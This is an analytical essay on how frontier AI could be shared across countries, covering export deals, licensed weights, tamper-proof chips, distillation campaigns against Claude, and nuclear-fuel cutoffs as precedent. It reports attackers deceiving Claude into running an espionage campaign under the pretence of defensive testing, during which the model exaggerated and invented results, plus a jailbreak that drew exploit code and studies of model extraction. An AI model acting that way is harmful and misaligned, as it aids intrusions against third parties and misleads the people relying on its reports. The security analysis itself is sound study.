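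The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Washington kept control of the chips through export licences. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

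The published terms divide control among several parties:

- The Emirati side has the site, its power supply, legal authority over everyone working there, and G42's own share of the chips.
- The American operators have the cloud software, the customer accounts and the models.
- The American government decides whether new and replacement chips arrive, and can restrict what the operators offer.

The announcements omit the terms that would matter most in a dispute: who holds the keys that decrypt the weights, whether the strongest models will be on the site, and what either government may do if the other breaks its commitments.

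If the two governments fell out and the UAE seized the buildings, the operators could revoke access credentials, and with good security the Emirati side would not get the model. It would still have the chips, which could run any model it obtained. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that one copy of DeepSeek v3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, needs eight Nvidia H200 chips. The GB300 is a newer and larger chip, so 35,000 of them could run more than 4,000 copies at once, each serving many users. The UAE could also use them to train its own models. A supplier that worries only about theft of the weights may therefore overlook the larger transfer of computing power.

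The campus also makes the UAE a supplier. A hospital in a neighbouring country that buys AI services from Abu Dhabi depends on the American operator, the US government and the Emirati government, any of which could interrupt the service.

### Weights licensed to a local operator

A provider can go further and give the weights to a company or agency in the recipient's country, under a licence that limits their use. For example, since 2025 Google has sold a version of its Gemini model that runs in a customer's own data centre, even one with no internet connection. Google can't shut down an offline machine remotely, so it has to rely on encryption, the contract and the customer's desire for later versions.

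*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most developed proposal for doing this between governments, sketching four institutions. Governments would first regulate training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safety standards, check compliance and promote access. A treaty on chips would let states import the most advanced ones only if the agency had certified their rules. The United States, its allies and leading companies would then jointly fund a project to train the most advanced models.

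Belfield considered two ways for this project to share a finished model. Users in member countries could reach it through a central API, which he thought would better protect it against theft and misuse. Or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt the model to local needs and run their own API. That would cut delays and spread the computing work, and he expected some members would want the weights anyway.

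He compared the licensed operators to power stations that receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant. Inspectors from the AI agency would check that nobody copied the model or retrained it to do something dangerous, much as IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts fuel.

The comparison with nuclear fuel is weakest on theft, which is also the greatest danger. An inspector can see that a fuel assembly is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would have to monitor the computers and their network connections instead of counting the stock. A fuel thief would also still need an enrichment plant, whereas someone who copied the weights would need only the hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips needed to run the best open-weight models of early 2025 cost about $256,000 for DeepSeek v3 and $300,000 for Meta's largest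 Llama 3.1 model at full precision. At those prices, a small company or a criminal group could afford to run a stolen model.

The operators' security would matter as much as their honesty. Belfield cites a security scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. A site needs SL4 or SL5 to resist a determined state. When he wrote, no AI company had reached SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Every licensed operator would add another site to defend, and thieves would need to breach only the weakest.

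Licensing a model to a local operator gives the recipient much better protection against a cutoff. The provider can cancel the licence, but the operator still has the model file, and local courts may side with the operator. To deal with smuggled chips, Belfield discusses chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a newly signed certificate. If a licensed operator's machines had this feature, the provider could shut them down, and the recipient would again have to worry about a cutoff.

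Belfield acknowledged that the members would not be equals. Giving every state a vote risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so he thought it more likely that the United States would make the decisions and consult the others, who could object or leave. His model was the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners had limited access and the United States got the most advanced capabilities first. Allies would have some bargaining power because they supply chip-making machines, engineers and cheap electricity. Countries without such assets have less to offer, and he left the terms on which they might take part to later research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly raised the possibility that a shared AI project might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that accept a governance regime.

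### Published weights and public infrastructure

Publishing a model's weights removes the need for a licence and for trust in the provider. The American telecommunications agency NTIA noted that users can run such models without sharing data with third parties. Solaiman and colleagues add that a local copy stays the same over time and doesn't depend on anyone outside. A ministry that has tested a model for reading X-rays can keep using that exact model as long as it has computers to run it.

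This independence requires owning the computers. Many users rent them from cloud companies, because a few hundred thousand dollars is a lot for a clinic or a small agency to spend on chips. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on an American cloud company's servers has escaped one foreign supplier but still depends on another.

Because a developer can't take back published weights, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers according to risk. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might eventually release some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, which would mean a return to licensing for the strongest models.

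*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the broadest plan for poorer countries and draws on several of these arrangements. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework calls for sharing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what a country needs in place before it can use what it receives.

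Transferring technology conflicts with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities whenever the same model is both useful and dangerous. The practical proposals in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) avoid much of this conflict by starting with modest technology. The main proposal is a shared public infrastructure of data, multilingual models and open interfaces. Countries would adapt small, efficient models for farming, health and schools, and a first hub on India's public supercomputers could provide free computing time. The initiative also proposed pooling patents and varying licence terms, as drug makers have done to get medicines to poorer countries.

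The scheme does well on the recipient's test. Two of the framework's contributors, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), argued earlier in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that access should not rely too heavily on American or Chinese control, and a country running its own copy of a small model is largely free of both. Suppliers also lose little, because a model that advises farmers in Hausa adds almost nothing to anyone's power. The drawback is that recipients go without the strongest models, which may be where most of the economic gain lies. If they ask for those too, someone will have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and recipients may object to the decision, as the Non-Aligned states did when enrichment was called "sensitive".

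### Chips that would enforce an irrevocable bargain

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study commissioned by Britain's research agency ARIA, explores whether special chips could combine the control an API gives the supplier with the privacy and permanence published weights give the recipient. The design would put an extra processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the device when it detects tampering. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block anything that broke agreed rules.

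A supplier could send a model to such chips in another country. Users there could run it but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards. Nobody outside that country would see their requests, and the supplier could not take the model back. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rules might permanently allow certain uses, such as running a model that the parties have confirmed to be safe. Changing the rules would require the cryptographic signatures of all or most member states, so the supplier could not later add an off switch on its own.

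One proposed version is revocable, with each device needing a regularly renewed operating licence. To stop one government from abusing the power to withhold licences, several major states could each be able to issue them. If the United States, China and France all had that power, the United States alone could not shut down Brazil's hospitals by refusing licences, because China or France could still issue them. The same rule would protect a state that was misusing its chips, as long as one of the three kept renewing its licences.

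A recipient would also need to trust the chips, since their designers might have built in a secret weakness. Rival blocs could design the chips jointly and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, the device could contain a processor from each bloc and lock if their outputs differed.

Aarne and Petrie have serious doubts about parts of this. A chip, like an API filter, can't detect what the user intends, so fixed rules can't catch most misuse. They consider tamper-proof casing a less established science than cryptography, and they expect that inspectors would still have to visit the machines. A state that secretly broke the protections on its own chips could refuse to sign the update that repaired them, and so become the only state free of the rules. They think this possibility alone might make binding rules unacceptable to major powers. They also doubt that the chips could reliably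 force a developer to share its models unless a trusted third party held them, so sharing would probably depend on an ordinary political promise.

The hardest problem for benefit-sharing is that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a model. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker slipped a thousand rigged devices into production, that check would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. If the attacker needed only one, the chance would fall to 0.1 percent. Continuous oversight of factories would help, but a patient attacker would still have much better odds than in uranium accounting, where stealing a little material gains little.

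Even chips that worked perfectly would secure access only to models already delivered. In a dispute, a supplier could leave those running but withhold the next generation, and the loss would grow as newer models improved. Aarne and Petrie propose a standing expectation that leading states share new models, perhaps at a market price, but concede that this asks those states to give up a very large advantage. They don't expect anything like their system until major governments consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology.

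## How access to an AI service becomes capability

Even when a provider keeps a model's weights on its own machines, users can turn the model's answers into capability in two ways. They can train their own model on the answers, which takes chips and skilled engineers. They can also use the answers directly to do something the provider meant to prevent, such as breaking into a computer network, which may take little more than an account.

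### What a student model learns from a stronger one

Distillation is routine inside AI companies. A developer has a large, expensive model (the teacher) answer many questions, then trains a smaller model (the student) to produce similar answers. The student costs less to run and keeps much of the teacher's skill. Copying a competitor's model works the same way, except that the copier gets the answers through an API and usually breaks the provider's terms of service.

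The student develops its own weights without ever receiving the teacher's, and it is good mainly at the kinds of tasks its makers chose to ask about. A small student can keep nearly all of a narrow skill while losing much of the teacher's broader knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Students that learned from it scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion weights, 49.1 percent with 7 billion and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. On competition mathematics, however, the student with 7 billion weights scored 92.8 percent, against the teacher's 97.3.

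A country gains little leverage from a store of another model's answers if it has no chips or engineers to train a model on them, just as a state with no enrichment plant gains little leverage from imported reactor fuel.

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese developers of getting access anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

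By this account, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools, while DeepSeek wanted its reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria to train another model. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

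Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own systems. It expressed high confidence but did not publish the records, so its attribution remains one company's claim. Anthropic also had an interest in making that claim, since it supports American limits on chip exports and presented the campaigns as an argument for them.

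*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune the next day, reported a sceptical reaction. Commentators pointed out that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had used for training. The article included no reply from the three companies. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK).

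The accusations have since grown. Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June, Lawfare reported. By September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, according to the American radio station WDEZ. That month the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI then reported a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

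Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper. When American officials complained in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. The evidence for large-scale harvesting is therefore fairly good, though the effect of that harvesting on Chinese models is a separate question.

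Most of these accounts were fraudulent, but a recipient in a sharing scheme would have legitimate ones. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 answers. A country with 100,000 people each making ten requests a day would receive more answers than that in a day, and would pass Anthropic's figure of 16 million in little over two weeks. A provider therefore can't recognise copying by volume alone. It has to look for many similar requests focused on one valuable skill, which is harder when a ministry sends all its offices' traffic through one account.

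### Why hiding probabilities protects so little

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs return the few highest probabilities along with the text. They give more information about the model than the chosen token does, so hiding them seems like a natural defence against copying.

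Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much that defence achieves. They first calculated how much a copier cannot know. Suppose an API shows the scores of the top K tokens out of a vocabulary of V, and the lowest score shown is τ. Each hidden token could have any score up to τ. The total probability of the hidden tokens could therefore lie anywhere between zero and

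U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ),

where Z is the sum of e^score over the tokens shown. The larger U is, the less the copier knows. For the model they tested, with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, U averaged 0.91 when the API showed 20 scores and 0.81 when it showed 100. Some APIs return true probabilities instead of relative scores. A copier can then work out exactly how much is hidden, and the uncertainty with 20 tokens shown fell to an average of 0.18.

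The researchers then measured how much skill got through anyway. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, on school mathematics problems, which raised its test accuracy from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. This improvement represented the private capability a provider would want to protect. Fresh copies of the original model learned from the improved one under different kinds of access. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model they had trained to write code.

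| What the student learned from | Student's maths accuracy | Share of the private maths skill recovered | Share of the private coding skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest few probabilities | 8.8 percent | 12 percent | 46 percent |
| All probabilities | 26.9 percent | 56 percent | 44 percent |
| Teacher's written answers | 43.0 percent | 96 percent | 100 percent |

The student models that learned maths from the teacher's probabilities were trained on probabilities for the problems, not on the teacher's solutions. The student trained on solutions needed only 2,000 of them. The skill apparently lies in the sequence of steps, which the text shows in full. Hiding probabilities therefore blocks only the less effective way to copy the skill, because a provider can't withhold the text without withholding the service.

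The exact percentages may not carry over to large commercial models. Both teacher and student were tiny, and the student began as an exact copy of the teacher's starting model, which makes copying about as easy as it can be. The value of hiding probabilities also depends on the skill, since in coding a student that saw only a few of them recovered nearly half.

Providers can also alter the text their models produce to make it less useful for training. However, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that published defences of this kind had mostly been tested against attackers who did not try to adapt, and that modest changes in the assumed attacker could change whether a defence was judged to work.

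Anthropic reports better results from protecting its model's reasoning and blocking suspicious requests. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence suggesting a cut of 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the figure rests on internal evaluations, and Anthropic does not know how long the defences will last.

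Anthropic's safeguards also affect ordinary customers. Since 24 September the company has charged for some requests that its filters block, and some developers have had to rewrite their software. The company claims a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, a country making a million requests a day could have up to a thousand legitimate ones blocked each day.

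One provider's defences may also push copiers towards another. IBTimes UK relayed anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls, but no published evidence confirms this. Copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) described this channel as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

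### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The American agencies call distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, and Anthropic says the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Researchers outside the large American developers mostly think it matters less.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, analyzed Anthropic's February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data, so this was enough to "meaningfully improve" a model in the later stages of training. But he would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' achievements.

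His main reason is that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and a competitor's answers can't replace them, so a company that distils still needs the chips and software to run this stage itself. Based on their published research, Lambert thinks the Chinese companies do this very well.

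Epoch AI reached a similar view by comparing computing budgets. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it, but calls the evidence patchy. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

A researcher's blog post, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), accepts that a stronger model's answers are an efficient way to get a model to start reasoning, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not stop it. The newsletter Interconnect argued that only some Chinese companies depend on distillation, because the large technology groups have data from their own products. It noted that Anthropic had not accused any of those groups, but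 Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, which weakens that part of the argument.

The outside estimates suggest that distillation is a useful supplement rather than a foundation. They are more persuasive than the agencies' description of it as "core" because they explain which parts of training distillation can't supply. But Lambert and Epoch AI both wrote before the larger accusations. On Lambert's assumptions, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times what he had considered. More data of the same kind probably brings diminishing returns, but distillation could matter more now than it did in February.

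Researchers also disagree about whether a distilled model can match the original. A White House memorandum in April claimed that models built through unauthorised distillation do not replicate the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skill of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Lambert likewise notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model once outperformed its larger Opus, and attributes this largely to distillation. A supplier should therefore not assume that a copy will always perform worse than the original.

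### When the answers are the capability

A general AI model's answers can include attack code, knowledge useful for weapons, or help with AI research, and the recipient can use these immediately without training a model. By contrast, electricity from a foreign reactor can't be turned into a bomb, however much the recipient buys.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty technology, finance and chemical companies and government bodies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators convinced the model that it was doing defensive security testing. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. A small number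 of the intrusions succeeded.

The group's tools were mostly open source and not sophisticated, but a few people could now direct much more work. The model exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its output by hand. Anthropic was able to detect the activity in September 2025 because the model ran on its machines, but some intrusions had already succeeded.

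Less skilled attackers have since adopted the method. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. In another case, criminals stole an AI account key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The key belonged to a customer the provider had already accepted, so identity checks would not have stopped the criminals. A government that buys access for a whole country would have many such keys to protect.

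These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, and it does not present them as typical. Only one, a distillation case, involved its most capable models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI has so far mainly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The agency put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated corporate attack at about £65, so an attacker can afford to fail many times.

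Requests for help with AI research are harder for a provider to recognise than attacks because they look like ordinary programming. A recipient's engineers could use the service to write training software, clean data or grade another model's answers, as DeepSeek reportedly did. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, but a filter can't detect the purpose of training code. Epoch AI thinks the research speed-up that leading companies get from their own models is perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects it to grow within a few years. If it does, a coding service supplied for its economic benefit would also help the recipient develop AI.

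### Answers as controlled technical data

American law already restricts exports of technical information, and lawyers have begun to ask whether those restrictions cover a model's answers, as in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. One set of rules covers defence-related technical data and another covers technology with both civilian and military uses. Both define what they control by its content, so a missile-guidance schematic would be covered whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

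The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert in the defence rules. In response to straightforward questions, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of defence equipment. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the test does not show how useful it would be.

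Both sets of rules exempt published information, and models learn largely from public text. The article gives three reasons why that exemption may not cover their answers:

- A model can combine scattered public facts into something that nobody had published.
- Some training data may not meet the legal definition of published, especially under the stricter defence rules.
- A private answer to one user is not itself a publication.

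For anyone sharing AI, the article's most important conclusion is that a provider serving a foreign university could break export law without knowing it. The user abroad is the recipient, so the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model. Civil penalties for export violations don't depend on intent, and the company would not automatically escape responsibility because a user tricked the model.

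Complying with export controls would be very difficult for an AI provider. Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the recipient's nationality and location, and users can misstate both. An expert can take hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, while a model answers in seconds. Blocking every subject the rules cover would remove much of aerospace, manufacturing and computing from the service. The article recommends concentrating on the most sensitive fields and accepting that filters will sometimes fail. This approach suits a sharing scheme better than a zero-failure standard, under which providers would be safest refusing foreign customers.

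### How long withheld weights protect a lead

Even perfect control over an API protects a supplier only until a comparable model is available elsewhere. Researchers usually measure a rival's lag as the time since the leaders reached the rival's current level. scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the rival will need to match today's best models, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A supplier deciding what to withhold needs the forward-looking figure, which is a forecast and much less certain.

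Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so this is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag. The true lag may be longer, since Lambert thinks the way Chinese developers treat tests makes them look closer than they are. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the lag of open models had stayed roughly constant, even though the gap in training computation had grown.

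Cybersecurity may be moving faster. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones. The institute found that the gap had shrunk during 2026.

Tests of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model released on 16 July 2026, show how uneven that gap is. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the tests and published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated an attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed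 models did so in six or seven.

In the other test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. The comparison is biased in both directions. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them. They also gave every model an easy network to attack, with no active defenders and a planned route through it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

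In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no publicly available model had completed its simulated corporate attack from start to finish. Moonshot planned to let anyone with enough chips download a model, Kimi K3, that could sometimes complete an exercise of that kind by the end of July. It later published the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

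The length of the lead therefore matters less to a supplier than whether a particular dangerous skill has become available elsewhere. Blocking attacks on weakly defended networks now achieves less for an API provider, because attackers can turn to Kimi K3, although the filter still stops those who lack the chips to run it. Blocking the browser exploits that Kimi K3 could not complete achieves much more. Designers of a scheme should expect to review its list of forbidden subjects every few months. American export law lets officials lift controls when comparable items are available from foreign sources. But officials apply this rule item by item, and according to Just Security's article, nobody designed it for models that can generate many kinds of controlled information.

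A short lag between closed and published models also helps the recipient. A state that loses its API account can fall back on a published model that performs about as well, on most tests, as the best closed model from six months earlier. It needs the chips to run that model, and it loses most in the areas where the newest models are furthest ahead.

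## When suppliers have cut recipients off

A fallback matters only if cutoffs happen, and since the 1970s they have affected Indian power stations, American utilities and British government scientists. A recipient can ask about each case what the supplier had promised, what triggered the cutoff, how much warning there was, what remedy was available and how the matter ended.

### The order book that closed in 1974

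Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) enriched nearly all the uranium that reactors outside the communist world used. The US government had spent two decades encouraging other countries to buy American reactors and rely on American fuel, but a utility had a firm claim to fuel only if it held a contract. In 1973 the AEC began to require customers to commit to fixed quantities about eight years before the first delivery. Utilities rushed to sign, and by the summer of 1974 they had ordered all that the three American plants could produce.

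That July the AEC stopped signing contracts. It also reclassified its contracts for about 45 foreign reactors as conditional. It would fill them only if American regulators let domestic reactors burn recycled plutonium, which would have freed some enrichment capacity. The regulators never did, and the Nixon administration assured the contract holders that they would get their fuel anyway. But within a few weeks, customers had learned that the AEC could change the terms of a contract after they had signed it.

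The US Atomic Energy Commission cut off foreign customers because its enrichment plants were fully booked, not to coerce them. It put its own capacity problem ahead of their need for fuel. The expected shortage never came, because utilities cancelled many of their planned reactors, but by then foreign customers had turned to French, Urenco and Soviet enrichment. The fuel reserves that governments later set up would not have helped these customers, who had lost their place in a queue for decades of supply, because the reserves hold only a few reactor loads.

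### Tarapur and a law passed after the contract

India's first nuclear power station, two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, had a much firmer promise of fuel. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply the station's enriched uranium for thirty years, and India would use no other.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. None of it came from the Tarapur power station, which ran on American fuel. Fuel shipments to Tarapur continued, with delays. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred nuclear exports to any country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty classes as a non-nuclear-weapon state, unless that country put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The act gave existing customers about two years to comply. India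 refused, arguing that Washington could not add a condition to an agreement halfway through its term.

In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such exports, unanimously rejected two shipments of nuclear fuel to India. President Carter overruled it. Congress could block the shipments only if both chambers voted to. The House voted against them by 298 to 98, but the Senate let them go by 48 to 46. It was clear that no further shipment would get through. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel until their supply agreement expired in 1993, with the original safeguards in place. India then bought fuel from China and later from Russia.

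The 1963 agreement gave India no court to appeal to, but India had leverage in the spent fuel that had built up over years in the station's cooling ponds. India needed American consent to extract the plutonium, and it argued that a supplier that broke the agreement could no longer insist on safeguards or consent. The United States helped to find a replacement supplier largely because it wanted to avoid testing that claim. A recipient loses this leverage if the supplier takes back the spent fuel, as Russia promised to do at Bushehr.

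Tarapur is the nuclear case that best supports recipients' fears of being cut off, since India had kept the terms that applied to the station. But the supplier also had a serious reason to act. India had just shown that civilian help could lead to a nuclear explosion, and carrying on as before would have signaled to every other customer that it could conduct a test without consequences.

### Iran's share of a French plant

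Iran tried to secure a supply of enriched uranium by buying part of the supplier. In 1974 the Shah's government agreed to lend France $1 billion towards Eurodif, a multinational company building an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Iran then took an indirect stake of about 10 percent, which entitled it to a matching share of the output.

The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped paying and asked for its loan back, and French companies claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. When Iran later wanted the uranium, France refused to deliver it. France made its first repayment in 1986, while groups close to Iran held French hostages in Lebanon, and the two governments reached a final settlement in 1991. Iran recovered its money with interest and kept its shares, but it never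 received any enriched uranium.

Iranian officials often cite Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers can't be trusted, but the record is less clear because Iran pulled out first. The case does show the limits of ownership. Iran's shares gave it a claim on the plant, but the plant was in France, French staff ran it, and the French government decided what could leave it. Shareholders in Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk are in the same position.

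### When the United States was the dependent one

American utilities bought about a quarter of their uranium enrichment from Russia in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. In May 2024 President Biden signed a ban on Russian enriched uranium that took effect that August. Because American enrichment plants couldn't fill the gap, the law allowed waivers until the end of 2027 for buyers with no other source, up to a declining annual limit.

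In November 2024 Russia responded to the American ban on its enriched uranium by restricting exports to the United States. Exporters needed permission for each delivery, with no transition period. Some shipments went ahead under Russian permits and American waivers, so the main effect was uncertainty. American buyers had contracts, but these gave little protection against a government decree, and their practical remedy was to buy elsewhere at higher prices.

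The American law gave American utilities more than three years to adjust, which also let Russia know when its sales would end. A seller that expects decades of business has a reason to deliver reliably. Once the buyer sets a date for leaving, that reason weakens as the date approaches, and the seller may prefer to stop first, while doing so still hurts the buyer. A recipient planning to leave a supplier should therefore build up its stocks before it announces the date.

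### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Uranium customers had months or years before a cutoff reached the power grid. Users of Anthropic's newest AI models had a few hours.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but only Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos 5, the less restricted version. That Friday afternoon, a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

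Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

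*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two conflicting accounts of how dangerous the jailbreak was and how much warning Anthropic had. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws. It later tested other models and reported that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic was defending its product, and nobody outside the company has published a full test. If its finding is right, the order withheld a capability that attackers could already get elsewhere. Whatever warning Anthropic received, its customers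 abroad received none.

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the order, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

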